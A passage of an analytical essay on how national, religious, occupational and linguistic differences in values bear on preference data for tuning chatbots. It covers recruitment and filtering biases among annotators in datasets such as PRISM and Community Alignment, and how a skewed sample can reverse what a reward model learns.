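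The survey may also exaggerate how much people differ within each country. Each participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions combined, or seven on each if the prompts were evenly divided. The main analysis leaves out every choice of the default answer, which Americans chose 61% of the time. That leaves about three choices per dimension for a typical American. If people picked at random among answers worth 0, 0.5 and 1, their averages over three choices would have a standard deviation of about 0.24, so even people with no preference between the values would scatter across much of the map. Some of the variation is surely real, but a longer questionnaire would give a better estimate of how much.

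Leaving out the default answer also hides a difference between countries. Italians chose it 53% of the time, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. The default usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so the 26-percentage-point gap between the United States and India may partly reflect different values. It may also reflect how well the answers read in translation, although half of the Indian participants saw them in English. When the team included the default choices, scores shifted towards self-expression but still varied widely within every country.

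The default choices also show that the between-country share of variance can be small even when countries clearly differ. The five percentages average 49%, and the variance between them is 0.0075. The total variance of a yes-or-no choice made 49% of the time is 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.25. Differences between countries therefore account for about 3% of the total variance, even though Americans accepted the default nearly twice as often as Indians did.

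For a dataset built on everyday prompts, recruiting in a sixth country might add less variety than recruiting more widely within the first five. The finding may not extend to prompts about faith, sex or the roles of husbands and wives, where ordinary surveys find the biggest national differences. Repeating the YouGov survey with prompts only on those subjects would test more fairly whether country matters to preference data. If the shares in that survey came close to the 26% and 31% in the World Values Survey, a model tuned to one country's choices on bereavement or marriage would serve people in another country noticeably worse.

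### The case for national culture

Defenders of the concept of national culture can accept most of these numbers and still dispute the conclusions drawn from them. In 2012, Michael Minkov and Hofstede compared regions within countries and found that the regions' average values cluster by nation. If nations were arbitrary groupings, regions on either side of a border should often resemble each other more than they resemble the rest of their own countries.

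Regions can cluster neatly by nation even when their inhabitants do not, partly because averaging removes most of the variation among individuals. Suppose again that 15% of the variance lies between countries, and that a survey reaches 100 people in each region. Averaging their answers divides the individual variance by 100, from 0.85 to 0.0085, while the variance between countries stays at 0.15. If regions of the same country did not truly differ, about 95% of the variance among regional averages would lie between countries. A shared translation or a national habit of answering would also pull regions of one country together, and averaging does not remove these effects.

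In 2021, Plamen Akaliyski and colleagues compared national culture to a gravitational field whose centre exerts some pull on everyone, even people far from it. As Wightman and colleagues summarise the argument, nations have a stronger effect on values than demographic differences within a country or religions that span the globe.

Schwartz, whose work with Fischer had found little agreement within countries, offered a different defence in 2014. He argued that a society's culture lies outside the individual, in the expectations and pressures that people meet in its schools, laws and workplaces. An atheist in a devout country lives under the same pressures as everyone else, whether or not she accepts the values behind them. On this view, the average of people's answers is an indirect sign of those pressures, and wide disagreement among individuals does not prove that the pressures are weak.

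There are good reasons to expect nations to have some effect on values. Taras and colleagues criticise the use of country as a proxy for culture, but they grant that political institutions, education and the media have long tended to stop at national borders. The border between North and South Korea, for instance, divides people with a shared language and history who have lived under very different governments for generations. The argument is weaker for a state such as Nigeria, which Britain created in 1914 by merging two neighbouring colonies for administrative convenience. Taras and colleagues also point out that migration, foreign study and international media now carry influences across borders more easily.

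Individuals do not fall into national types. Ralston, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *Are societal-level values still relevant measures in the twenty-first century businessworld?*, used a statistical procedure to divide 9,147 businesspeople from 39 societies into ten groups by their scores on five work values. The groups did not reproduce the country clusters of an influential earlier study, such as Anglo, Confucian and Latin American, which the team expected to reappear if people within each society held similar values. Apart from Austria, no society had more than about a third of its respondents in any one group.

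One group contained 85% of the Austrians and nobody from any other society. This looks more like a quirk in the Austrian data than a sign that Austrian managers are unusually like-minded. Ralston and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using a society's average to represent its whole workforce. Their results support this but do not refute Minkov and Hofstede. When differences between countries account for a small share of the variation and each person has only five scores, individuals would scatter across the groups even if every country had a distinct average.

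Schwartz's defence suits a developer who wants a chatbot to recognise local norms. It is less useful to one who wants to record what local people would choose, because people may resent the norms they live under. For that purpose, the useful comparison is between country and other facts a developer could learn about an annotator.

Wightman and colleagues used the European Social Survey's 2023–24 answers from 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel to measure how closely each person's answers on values matched those of ten commercial language models. Country alone explained about as much of the variation in that match as 15 social and demographic traits together, including education, income, occupation and religion. Differences in the make-up of national populations could not account for the gaps between countries. This is indirect evidence about values, because the study measured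 closeness to models. The countries are also more alike than a worldwide sample would be. Country and the 15 traits together explained substantially more than either did alone, so a developer who records only an annotator's country, or only those traits, will miss differences that the other would reveal.

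## Would religion, class, region or language mark out a culture better?

Country is a crude label for culture, but few alternatives are better on their own. In surveys of individuals, people from different countries differ more in their values than people of different religions, incomes or levels of education. Occupation may predict attitudes to work better than country does, and religion adds information that country doesn't capture. A developer who can ask annotators only one question about their background should probably still ask about country, and the best second question depends on what the prompts are about.

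### Occupation and class

The best case for occupation comes from the 558-study analysis by Taras and colleagues, which also sorted its samples by traits other than country. Seven categories of occupation, including clerks, top managers and students, accounted for about half of the variance in acceptance of unequal power, compared with the 16–21% that country accounted for across the four dimensions. Occupation also accounted for more variance than country in individualism, but less in competitiveness (12.8% against 18.5%). Country had an advantage in that last comparison because the analysis used 32 countries and regions, and a larger number of groups tends to account for more variance. The F-statistic, which adjusts for this, was 18.3 for occupation and 6.2 for country.

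Socio-economic status gave similar results, but this is hardly independent evidence, because the team coded status largely from occupation. Age and gender did badly. An algorithm that searched for groups with similar levels of individualism found four, divided by personal and national wealth, with poorer people more collectivist. Taras and colleagues suggest that a Manhattan lawyer may share more work values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away. They don't claim the same of language, food or traditions.

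Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018) found a different ranking in *A New Way to Look at the Data*. They used World Values Survey answers from 86,272 people in 60 countries on 22 subjects, including trust, moral attitudes and personal values. For each pair of groups, such as Americans and Yemenis, they calculated how much the two groups' answers overlapped. The third column below converts their average overlaps into approximate gaps between group means.

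| Grouping | Average overlap | Gap in standard deviations | Lowest overlap for any pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 84% | 0.40 | 6% (personal and sexual morality) |
| Religion | 90% | 0.25 | 66% (violence, including domestic violence) |
| Income | 96% | 0.10 | 79% (left–right politics) |
| Education | 96% | 0.10 | 74% (personal and sexual morality) |
| Age | 96% | 0.10 | 65% (wanting an exciting life) |
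| Gender | 97% | 0.08 | 90% (wanting an exciting life) |

The last column makes country look like a somewhat stronger divider than it is, because 60 countries make 1,770 pairs and gender makes only one. The averages do not have that problem, and country is still the strongest divider on them.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Taras and colleagues compared the averages of whole samples, whereas Hanel and colleagues compared individuals, which is closer to what a preference dataset records. But Hanel and colleagues' method probably understates the differences between income groups. Respondents placed themselves relative to other households in their own country, so the poorest group combines poor Swedes with poor Rwandans, whose living standards are very different. Their average also includes comparisons between neighbouring steps on the income scale, which are unlikely to differ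 much.

Hanel and colleagues did not test occupation, so the claim about the two lawyers is still open. Acceptance of unequal power is also the value a clerk and a top manager seem most likely to disagree on. Occupation could matter a lot for prompts about handling a difficult boss and very little for prompts about a funeral.

### Religion

Religion crosses borders, so it offers a fairly direct test of whether country is the wrong unit. *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries* (White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan, 2021) used World Values Survey answers from 243,118 people in 88 countries. Its measure, the cultural fixation index, is adapted from a statistic geneticists use to compare populations.

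People who shared both a religious tradition and a level of commitment to it gave more similar answers than people who did not, whether or not they lived in the same country. This held even without the overtly religious questions. Non-religious people in different countries also resembled one another. But country predicted people's values more strongly than religious tradition did.

A form that asks for people's religion can easily miss how committed they are to it. A box marked "Catholic" groups someone who attends Mass every week with someone who has not been since childhood. In *Religion and global cultural diversity*, Bentzen, Knudsen and colleagues found that, after they removed the average effect of denomination, countries still differed more on religion than on the other values in the analysis, such as the importance of family, work and politics. A developer collecting choices about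 how a chatbot should console the bereaved would therefore want to ask annotators which religion they belong to and how much religion matters to them.

### Ethnicity, language and region

Ethnicity predicts answers to many questions but explains very little of the variation in those answers. In *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity*, Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2015) studied 76 countries and found that ethnicity was a statistically significant predictor for 43% of questions in the average country, after controlling for age, sex, education and income. Chance would produce about 5%. The figure was 67% in South Asia and 17% in Latin America. But differences between ethnic groups accounted for only 1.2% of the variance within a country, while differences between countries accounted for 7.4% of the variance worldwide.

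The two results are compatible because a significance test with about 1,500 respondents per country can detect even a small difference. Even in India, where ethnic groups differed most, ethnicity accounted for less than 7.4% of the variance. Small differences can still have consequences, as the same paper found civil conflict more likely in countries where ethnicity and values overlap more.

A worldwide dataset would also struggle to define ethnicity. Desmet and colleagues defined it by language in Zambia, where more than 99% of respondents counted as black but spoke 18 languages, and by race in Venezuela, where everyone reported speaking Castilian Spanish. Asking only about race or only about language would have shown almost no diversity in one of the two countries.

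Language does about as well as country in some studies. Ng, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Variability in Values Attributed to Culture*, analysed 144,857 workers from 31 major language groups and found that language accounted for 7–17% of the variance, depending on the value. It is hard to know how much of this is due to language itself, because some languages, such as Japanese, have most of their speakers in one country, so a difference between language groups may be a difference between countries. Flaws in translation could also widen the gap. Language has a practical advantage because a chatbot's user reveals it in the first message, whereas country, religion and class usually stay hidden.

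How much it helps to divide a country into regions varies from place to place and over time. Germany is a good test because East and West lived under different governments for four decades. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2023), in *Endogenous Partitions*, had an algorithm sort German respondents into two groups using only their answers. In 1997, easterners made up 65% of one group and 28% of the other. In 2018 the figures were 20% and 10%. The later survey evidently included a smaller share of easterners, so odds give a fairer comparison. The odds of living in the East were nearly five times as high in the more eastern group as in the other in 1997, and more than twice as high in 2018. A developer who split Germany in two because of the 1997 results would now be separating people who have grown more alike.

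*Cultural Distance Between Subnational Regions is Associated With Higher Conflict* gives another reason to pay attention to region. It measured the cultural distance between regional, ethnic, religious, educational, income and class groups in 95 countries. Only distance between regions was reliably associated with worse outcomes, including corruption, weaker democracy and a greater risk of civil conflict. This is evidence that regional differences matter politically, but it doesn't show whether they are the largest differences.

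Taras and colleagues are more sceptical about regions, because each region still contains both rich and poor people. They expect regions to differ mainly where different kinds of people live in them. They quote the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who flew five thousand miles to look for moral variation and later found more of it in a poor neighbourhood near his own university.

Surveys can sample below the national level, but the samples quickly become small. For questions about what children should learn, Bentzen and colleagues assembled answers from 467,690 people in 2,333 districts of 109 countries, an average of about 200 people per district across surveys that began in 1981. Religious values again varied most from district to district.

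### Groups found from people's answers

Another approach is to ignore traits and group people who give similar answers. Desmet and colleagues do this separately for each of 81 countries in the latest World Values Survey, and the German test above was a check on their method. They put the answers to about 200 questions on a scale from 0 to 1, then compress them into a few scores that keep as much of the variation as possible. The k-means algorithm divides respondents into a chosen number of groups so that each person's scores are closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. The researchers run it 1,000 times from random starting points and keep the division with the least disagreement within groups.

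With two groups and two scores per person, disagreement within groups fell by an average of 41.5%. Dividing people by gender reduced it by 1.3%, and dividing them at the median level of education by 3.0%.

This comparison is lopsided, because the algorithm picks its groups to maximise that reduction and would find groups even where none existed. If everyone's opinions fell along a single bell curve with no clusters, cutting the curve at its mean would remove 2/π, or 64%, of the variance. The study's average with one score per person was only slightly higher, at 68%. With two scores, a bell-shaped cloud without clusters would give between 32% and 64%, depending on how unequal the two scores' variances are, and 41.5% is well inside that range. The large figure is therefore weak evidence that countries really contain two camps, though the small figures for gender and education are informative.

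The method does find real groups when they are far enough apart. Desmet and colleagues pooled respondents from the United States, China and Zimbabwe, hid their nationalities and used the method to sort them into three groups. One group contained about 98% of the Zimbabweans and 18% of the Americans, another contained 97% of the Chinese respondents, and the third contained 80% of the Americans.

Within one country, recruiting for such groups is difficult. No address list or annotation platform records which group a person belongs to, and no census shows how large each group should be. Visible traits predict membership only weakly. One of the best predictors was belonging to no religious denomination, and even that differed by an average of only 21 percentage points between the two groups. If the groups are equal in size and 40% of one and 20% of the other have no religion, a non-religious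 recruit has a 67% chance of being from the first group, and a religious recruit has a 57% chance of being from the second.

A developer could instead give applicants a short values questionnaire and recruit until both groups were full. But the questions would have to differ by country, because the groups divided mainly over religion and morality in the United States and largely over confidence in government and other institutions in Nigeria. The developer would also be selecting annotators by their opinions, and would have to defend the proportions it chose.

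### How well traits predict one annotator's judgment

A group average may describe any particular member poorly, and assuming otherwise is called the ecological fallacy. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, looked for it in ratings of toxic comments. They took a model that predicts each annotator's ratings separately and added components specific to each demographic group, but this did not significantly improve the predictions.

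Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, repeated the exercise with large language models, training them on annotators' gender, age, race and education. Again they found no significant gain, though training on the same person's other annotations helped by a relatively large margin. The four traits were the ones that all of their datasets recorded, and three of them are among the weakest dividers in the table above. Religion and country might have done better. Judging whether a comment is offensive is also a different task from choosing the answer one would like to receive.

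The live conversations in PRISM are closer to that second task. Kirk and colleagues tested whether identity predicted which topics people chose to discuss, and only 11% of the coefficients for identity traits were statistically significant. Chance would account for 1 to 5 of those 11 percentage points, depending on how strict the test is.

The composition of a sample can decide which answer wins, even when demographic traits are nearly useless for personalising a chatbot. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another prefer the religious answer to a question about grief. Knowing a person's group raises the chance of guessing their choice correctly only from 50% to 55%. But a developer who recruits only from the first group will record a majority for the religious answer, and one who recruits only from the second will record a majority against it.

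### The cost of finer groups

Combining several traits should produce groups whose members are more alike, but each added trait multiplies the number of combinations, or cells. Suppose a developer divides one country into six regions, five religious categories, four levels of education and eight first languages. That makes 6 × 5 × 4 × 8 = 960 cells. Recruiting 50 people for each would take 48,000 annotators, 16 times the number YouGov surveyed in India for Community Alignment. A sample of 3,000 would average about three people per cell. Adding gender and three age bands would bring the total to 5,760 cells.

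Even with 50 people in a cell, the estimate is rough. If half of them prefer a response, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. Some cells would also be nearly impossible to fill. If a combination describes one adult in 10,000, a recruiter sampling at random would have to screen about 500,000 people to find 50. The same scarcity makes it hard to weight a sample cell by cell.

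The benefit is probably modest. If religion, class, region and language together explained 10% of the variance within the country, a generous assumption given that ethnicity explains 1.2%, knowing all four for a person would reduce the typical error in predicting their answer by about 5%.

Filling each category separately and ignoring the combinations takes far fewer annotators. The example then has 6 + 5 + 4 + 8 = 23 groups, and a sample of 3,000 would contain an average of 375 speakers of each language, with fewer for the rarer ones. The developer has to assume, for instance, that schooling shifts people's choices in much the same way whatever their religion. Where that assumption looks doubtful, the developer can combine only the traits relevant to the prompts. For questions about mourning and marriage, five religious categories and three levels of observance make 15 combinations, so 100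 people in each would mean 1,500 annotators.

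## Who ends up as an annotator, and who is filtered out?

Annotators are the people left after a series of filters, and nobody designed most of those filters with values in mind. To supply preference data, a person usually needs an internet connection, a device that can run the task, knowledge that the platform exists and a way to receive its payments. The next filters are English instructions, eligibility screens, the task itself and checks on the quality of the work. In the datasets that report who took part, annotators are mostly young, well educated and able to work in English.

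Mild filters compound quickly. Suppose 80% of a country's adults left school early and 20% went to college, and that at each of the seven steps 70% of the first group and 90% of the second get through. About 8% of the early leavers (0.7⁷) and 48% of the college group (0.9⁷) get through all seven, so early leavers make up 80% of the population but only 41% of the annotators.

The later filters are easier to study than the earlier ones because people leave a record when they abandon a task, but there is no record of people who have never heard of the platform.

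### Getting onto a platform

Developers build most annotation tools for desktop computers, which shuts out people who only have a phone. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, reports that about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies are limited to smartphones. It cites a 2022 assessment of how well small paid tasks work on phones, which is an unusual source for a population statistic, so the figure is best read as "a large share". Preference tasks are especially hard to do on a phone. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues showed annotators four answers at each turn and had to warn them that the page had two scroll bars.

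Researchers often call people outside rich countries "hard to reach". Munir and colleagues report in their review that De, Kanthawala and Maddox reject that description and blame platforms and Western ideas of rigour, rather than a lack of willing participants. The review's own example is letting farmers who cannot read give their labels aloud. In a preference task, annotators could similarly listen to recorded answers and say which they prefer, though this would take longer and cost more.

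A person with a laptop still has to be in the pool the developer recruits from. Many researchers use Prolific, an online platform where people sign up for paid studies. When Kirk and colleagues recruited there for PRISM in late 2023, workers outside the United States and the United Kingdom were concentrated in Europe and North America, and a few countries had most of their continents' workers.

Prolific's participant pool still has large gaps. Agarwal and colleagues (2026) wanted people in five countries to judge the models they had trained on PLURAL. Prolific had enough participants in India, Brazil and Japan, but too few in Malaysia and Zimbabwe. English is an official language in Zimbabwe and many Malaysians speak it, so language alone can't explain the shortage.

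Some groups are present in the pool, but the people who represent them are unusual. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), an experiment on how chatbots correct users' mistakes, recruited 300 English, German and Chinese speakers through Prolific. The Chinese speakers had more education than the other two groups. The researchers tried to balance the groups in preliminary experiments, but there were too few Chinese speakers to do this at scale.

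Other platforms have very different workforces. Williams, de los Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean*, write that most crowdworkers live in poorer countries and most clients in richer ones. They surveyed 100 workers in 16 countries on Toloka, a platform for small online tasks. Half the workers were men and half women. The workers were better off than the Indian crowdworkers described in earlier research, and far more were single.

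The survey covered a hundred people across 16 countries, or about six per country, so it can't describe any national workforce. It does suggest that crowdworkers in one region are a poor guide to those in another. Williams and colleagues also point out that research has concentrated on workers in the United States and India, which leaves developers with little information about workers elsewhere.

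Joining a platform doesn't guarantee work on it. Williams and colleagues cite a study that found some online job advertisements excluded applicants from Bangladesh and Pakistan outright. They also cite a study of a Spanish-language freelancing site, where Latin American workers were 42% less likely than others to win jobs posted by employers in Spain. News reports describe Venezuelan workers staying online around the clock because well-paid tasks appear at hours that suit other time zones. Venezuelans with day jobs or small children would miss many of those tasks.

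Annotators also need a way to receive payment. People without a bank account or a supported online wallet cannot collect the money, and those who never apply for this reason cannot be counted from any dataset. Even people who can collect their pay may not keep it. Williams and colleagues cite research on Indian women whose crowdwork earnings went straight to their husbands. A woman in that position can still annotate, but she has less reason to.

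### How PRISM reached 75 countries

Kirk and colleagues collected the PRISM data through Prolific between 22 November and 22 December 2023. They recruited only English speakers and paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. They wanted both depth within countries and breadth across world regions, but with 1,500 places to fill, they had to trade one against the other.

For depth, the team used samples matched to a simplified version of the census by age, ethnicity and gender. These were available only for the United Kingdom and the United States, and each needed at least 300 people. The samples still differed somewhat from recent census figures, and the team could correct only part of the difference.

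To cover more countries, they set up 33 further studies, one for each remaining country with more than one eligible worker. They set quotas to recruit a similar number of people from each world region, and balanced men and women where they could. But some countries had so few eligible workers, perhaps two or three, that no quotas could have made the sample representative of the nation.

The 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries but lived in only 38. At least 37 of the 75 birth countries therefore have no resident in the dataset and are represented only by people who left. A few participants came from countries without a study of their own, for instance because their Prolific details were outdated or wrong, and the team kept them.

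Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their sample remained disproportionately White, Western and educated. Agarwal and colleagues report that over 65% of participants were White and over 40% came from the United States or the United Kingdom, which together have about 5% of the world's population. Much of the two countries' overrepresentation comes from the matched samples meant to represent them well, because two samples of at least 300 people fill at least 40% of the 1,500 places.

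Only 10% of participants said they were not at all familiar with language models, and 84% had used one, either directly or inside another product. This was about a year after ChatGPT's release, when the share of the general public who had used one was probably much lower. People who had avoided chatbots, perhaps because they disliked the idea or found them useless in their own language, had little influence on the results.

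### English at the door

PRISM is almost entirely in English, so its language filter is obvious. Community Alignment also filters by English, but this is easier to miss because two-thirds of its comparisons are in other languages. The company that recruited and managed its annotators screened applicants for some proficiency in English. French and Italian annotators read answers in their own languages, but the task instructions were in English everywhere, and annotators had to explain their choices in English so that the company's staff could audit the explanations.

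A woman in Lucknow who reads and writes only Hindi could therefore have compared the Hindi answers, but not followed the instructions or explained herself to the auditors. In India's 2011 census, only about one person in ten reported speaking English, even as a second or third language. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences may not represent places where people speak no English, and suspect that the English requirement made it harder to recruit people with less education.

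The team had already paid professionals to translate more than a thousand prompts, so translating the instructions would have added little cost. Auditing explanations in five languages would have cost more, but the pool of annotators would have been considerably wider if the team had let them write in their own language and audited a translation.

Outside India, the team confirmed that every annotator was a native speaker of the language assigned to their country. This requirement makes sense for judging style in French or Portuguese, but in the United States it excludes people who grew up speaking Spanish and now use English every day. Hispanic or Latino annotators made up 7% of the American sample, compared with about 19% of residents in the 2020 census. The requirement may not explain the whole gap, since 18% of the American annotators declined to give their ethnicity and some who are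 both White and Hispanic may have ticked "White".

Some eligibility screens select people by their judgments. OpenAI, for example, tested whether its InstructGPT contractors agreed with its researchers. Such a test excludes careless people, but it also excludes careful people who disagree with the researchers, and these people are the most needed in a dataset of diverse preferences.

### What went wrong with Community Alignment's targets

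Zhang and colleagues tried harder than most to get a balanced set of annotators. They gave their vendor target distributions for age, gender, education and ethnicity in each of the five countries. The vendor paid annotators between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. They collected the data in April and May 2025 and again in September and October.

The targets described users of generative AI, not the whole adult population. For ethnicity, where the team had no figures on users, it used the census or the nearest substitute. The targets therefore combined two populations.

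The first wave missed the targets by so much that researchers sought out under-represented groups in the second. The figures below cover both waves, so they reflect that correction.

| Country | Annotators | Aged 18–34 | Aged 55 or over | Men | Finished post-secondary education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,192 | 74% | 4% | 69% | 82% |
| Brazil | 703 | 51% | 8% | 56% | 74% |
| United States | 672 | 42% | 12% | 55% | 77% |
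| Italy | 531 | 48% | 9% | 56% | 75% |
| France | 505 | 45% | 8% | 50% | 77% |

The last column combines two of the dataset's categories, post-secondary graduates and people who have started or completed a graduate degree. The French age figures are slightly low because about 12% of French annotators have no age recorded.

The vendor could usually invite people who matched the targets, but many of them never became annotators. Zhang and colleagues blame availability, lack of engagement and the complexity of the task. As a result, men outnumbered women by more than two to one in the Indian sample, although the team had aimed for an even split.

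Domestic pressures may explain part of the shortage of Indian women. Munir and colleagues describe South Asian women who annotate in secret, on cheap hardware, because their families disapprove. But that research may not apply well here, because most of Community Alignment's Indian annotators were graduates earning at least $28 an hour, whereas much of the research on Indian women in crowdwork is about poorer workers. Nobody appears to have asked the women who dropped out why they did.

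Older annotators had difficulty in every country. Those over 55 had so much trouble with the software that staff had to help them by live video call, and even then their work often arrived late or incomplete. An older person who struggles with the software may still have a clear view on how to answer someone in mourning. Filtering people by software skill is hard to defend because that skill has nothing to do with the preferences the dataset is meant to record.

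Low pay does not seem to have been the main obstacle, since even the lowest rate was about two and a half times what PRISM paid. Offering higher rates to annotators with more education may even have worsened the education skew, because the best-paid places went to the people who were already easiest to recruit.

### Who finishes, and who counts for more

In PRISM, 1,396 of the 1,500 people who completed the opening survey went on to talk to the models, a loss of 7%. A low dropout rate is expected, since these people had already chosen to take online studies for money. Community Alignment probably lost a much larger share, because annotators had to complete ten multi-turn training tasks before the main work began.

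Among annotators who finish, those who complete more conversations have more influence. The median annotator in Community Alignment completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249. If a developer trains a model on all the comparisons, the busiest annotator has nearly ten times the influence of the median one. A retired person or a student short of money could reach such a total, but a nurse working double shifts probably could not. PRISM reduced this imbalance by asking each annotator for six conversations.

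Researchers exclude some people who completed the task when they prepare the data for analysis. Munir and colleagues cite a finding that 42% of experiments dropped minority groups at this stage by removing categories with few members. A researcher with only two or three people from a country may have no good alternative, but should still note in the dataset's description that those people are missing from the results.

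### Quality checks

Developers have to check the work, because annotators can click at random and still get paid. Some checks are more likely than others to remove someone for an honest opinion.

Zhang and colleagues used attention tests in which only one answer was relevant to the prompt. If the prompt asked for a school science essay, one answer was an essay and the others offered a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Annotators who failed two or more of these tests in training had to leave. The test is fair because a traditional Indian grandmother and a secular French student should both pick the essay.

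The team's other main check was riskier because it depended on written English. Auditors rated annotators' explanations of their choices as high, medium or low in quality. At least 85% of the explanations from each group of up to 500 trainees had to rate medium or better before the group could move on. The team later removed annotators who repeatedly wrote poor explanations. An annotator in Kanpur who made a thoughtful choice but explained it clumsily in English could therefore look careless. Zhang and colleagues removed more than 350 annotators in all, equal to about a tenth of the final sample. They do not report how those people differed from the ones who stayed, so readers cannot tell whether the checks widened the skew.

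Checks based on agreement are the most dangerous for preference data. Munir and colleagues argue that standard measures of reliability are higher when annotators agree, so dropping the people who disagree is an easy way to improve the score. That may do little harm in a task with a correct answer, such as transcribing a street sign, but when a dataset is meant to record how people differ, it removes those differences.

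### Guessing what the client wants

An annotator who passes every check may still not give honest preferences. In the studies that Munir and colleagues reviewed, workers in poorer countries who feared losing their pay suppressed their own views and tried to guess "what the requester wants". The review does not estimate how often this happens, but workers who need the money have a clear incentive to do it when the client can reject work without explaining why.

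Guessing what the client wants would probably make countries look more alike in preference data. If annotators in Brazil and India both assume that an American technology company wants a neutral, secular answer, both will choose it more often than they would if they went by their own preferences. A developer could then wrongly conclude that the two groups share a value, when they share only an assumption about the client.

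Practice may make annotators better at guessing what a client wants. *Pushback in a Haystack* notes that many Prolific workers have evaluated AI systems and produced data for them. Someone who has rated thousands of answers under other companies' rules has learned what those companies consider a good answer, and may find it hard to stop applying their standards when a new client asks for a personal opinion.

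Clear instructions help somewhat. PRISM gave no guidelines about what a good answer looks like. Zhang and colleagues told Community Alignment's annotators to rely only on their own opinion and to ignore what the company might value. But those annotators also knew that somebody might read their explanations, and the instructions may not outweigh that. Using unpaid volunteers would remove the fear of losing money, but only people who can afford to work for free would take part.

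### False details and AI-written answers

Annotators sometimes have a financial reason to misstate where they live, such as when employers reject applicants from certain countries or pay more to people in others. Kirk and colleagues found that some Prolific profiles were out of date or wrong, so a platform's records are not always reliable. These errors are not evidence of fraud, since a worker may have moved.

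The education figures in Community Alignment are open to the same doubt. The vendor's rates depended on education, so annotators with unfinished degrees had a motive to claim finished ones. Zhang and colleagues do not describe how the vendor checked such claims, so the 82% figure for India may be somewhat inflated. False claims could hardly account for most of it, because the English requirement strongly favours graduates.

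AI-written answers are a newer problem. Kirk and colleagues discouraged participants from using language models to write their responses. Zhang and colleagues removed annotators whom they suspected of using AI tools for their explanations, but don't report how many they removed for this reason. Suspicion is an unreliable test because current chatbots can easily write two plausible sentences about why someone preferred an answer.

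Annotators who choose honestly and use a chatbot only to put their reasons into good English still record their own preferences. Asking the chatbot which answer is better damages the data, because the chatbot's choice is then recorded as that of a person in Brazil or India. Since current models' answers lean towards secular and self-expression values, this would push every country's data in the same direction.

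The English requirement makes the first kind of delegation more tempting. Annotators with weak English may be removed for poor explanations if they write their own, or for suspected AI use if they get help. Either way, the dataset loses them. Asking for a short voice recording in the annotator's own language would make cheating somewhat harder without penalising poor English.

### India's annotators beside India's adults

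The Indian sample in Community Alignment is the largest and the least representative. India's latest complete census, from 2011, gives a rough standard of comparison.

| | Community Alignment's Indian annotators | India in the 2011 census |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–34 | 74% | about 46% of adults |
| Aged 55 or over | 4% | about 19% of adults |
| Men | 69% | 51.5% of the population |
| Graduates | 82% | about 9% of adults |

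The census is old. India's population has aged a little since then, which would widen the gap in the first two rows, and many more people now have degrees, which would narrow the gap in the last row. The definitions of a graduate may also differ.

Education is by far the largest distortion. A graduate was about 45 times as likely as a non-graduate to end up in the dataset if 9% of adults were graduates, and about 25 times as likely if the share has since risen to 15%. People under 35 were between three and four times as likely to take part as older adults, and men about twice as likely as women. Of these three traits, the team's balanced subsets leave only education uncorrected.

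Much of the age gap comes from the choice of target population, which was users of generative AI. In India, 74% of the full sample was under 35, compared with 46% of the adult population, a gap of 28 percentage points. The balanced subset was 67% aged 18 to 34 and fell within 5 points of the target, so the target was between about 62% and 72%. The choice of target therefore accounts for about 16 to 26 points of the gap, and missing the target accounts for the other 2 to 12. The shortage of women comes instead from recruitment, which aimed for an even split and missed it.

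A company tuning a chatbot for its current users has good reason to collect preferences from people who use generative AI, and a farmer who will never open the app has less at stake in how it comforts grieving people. But the resulting data describe Indian chatbot users, and a developer should not present them as the preferences of India as a whole.

Defining the target population as chatbot users is also circular. People who find chatbots unhelpful in their language, or disrespectful of their religion, are less likely to use them. They then fall outside the target, so the next model is trained without data from them on what put them off. A developer who hopes to reach new users needs to collect preferences from people who don't yet use chatbots.

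The evidence that these annotators are mostly urban is indirect. PRISM's survey covered age, gender, work, marriage, education, ethnicity, religion, English, country of birth and country of residence, but not whether people lived in a city or a village. Community Alignment's demographic tables don't include this either. In the 2011 census, 31% of Indians lived in towns and cities. Graduates, English speakers and people with fast internet connections are more common there, so an urban majority among the Indian annotators is very likely, but nobody knows whether it is 60% or 95%. One survey question on whether annotators live in a city, a town or a village would settle this.

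## How far does a skewed sample change what a model learns?

The effect depends on how far a group's share of the sample differs from its share of the population, and on how much that group disagrees with everyone else. A sample with too many graduates, for example, does little harm on questions that graduates and non-graduates answer alike. Where they disagree, it can make a minority's choice look like the majority's, and training can then make that choice the model's usual answer.

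### The arithmetic for two groups

Suppose a population consists of graduates and everyone else, and annotators choose between responses A and B. The error in the sample's result is:

bias = (graduates' share of the sample − their share of the population) × (share of graduates who prefer A − share of others who prefer A)

Suppose graduates make up 14% of a country's adults but 82% of its annotators, as they do in Community Alignment's Indian sample. Suppose also that annotators compare two responses to a question about grief, and that 60% of graduates and 35% of other adults prefer response A, the secular one.

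- Among all adults, support for A is (0.14 × 0.60) + (0.86 × 0.35) = 38.5%.
- Among annotators, it is (0.82 × 0.60) + (0.18 × 0.35) = 55.5%.
- The bias is 0.68 × 0.25, or 17 percentage points.

Most adults prefer the religious answer, but most choices in the sample favor the secular one. A reward model fitted to the sample would score the secular answer 0.22 higher than the religious one. If it were fitted to the choices of all adults, it would score the secular answer 0.47 lower. The skew therefore reverses which answer the model is trained to favor.

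A skewed sample does less harm to a model trained this way if most annotators still prefer the same answer as most adults. If 20% of adults and 37% of annotators preferred A, the model would still learn to favour B. But a developer who wanted the model to give each answer as often as people prefer it would get the proportions wrong whether or not the skew changed the majority preference.

Most preference datasets have only one annotator per prompt, so a reward model learns how to answer a question about grief from many similar prompts, not from several annotators' votes on that one. The same skewed sample of annotators labels all of those prompts.

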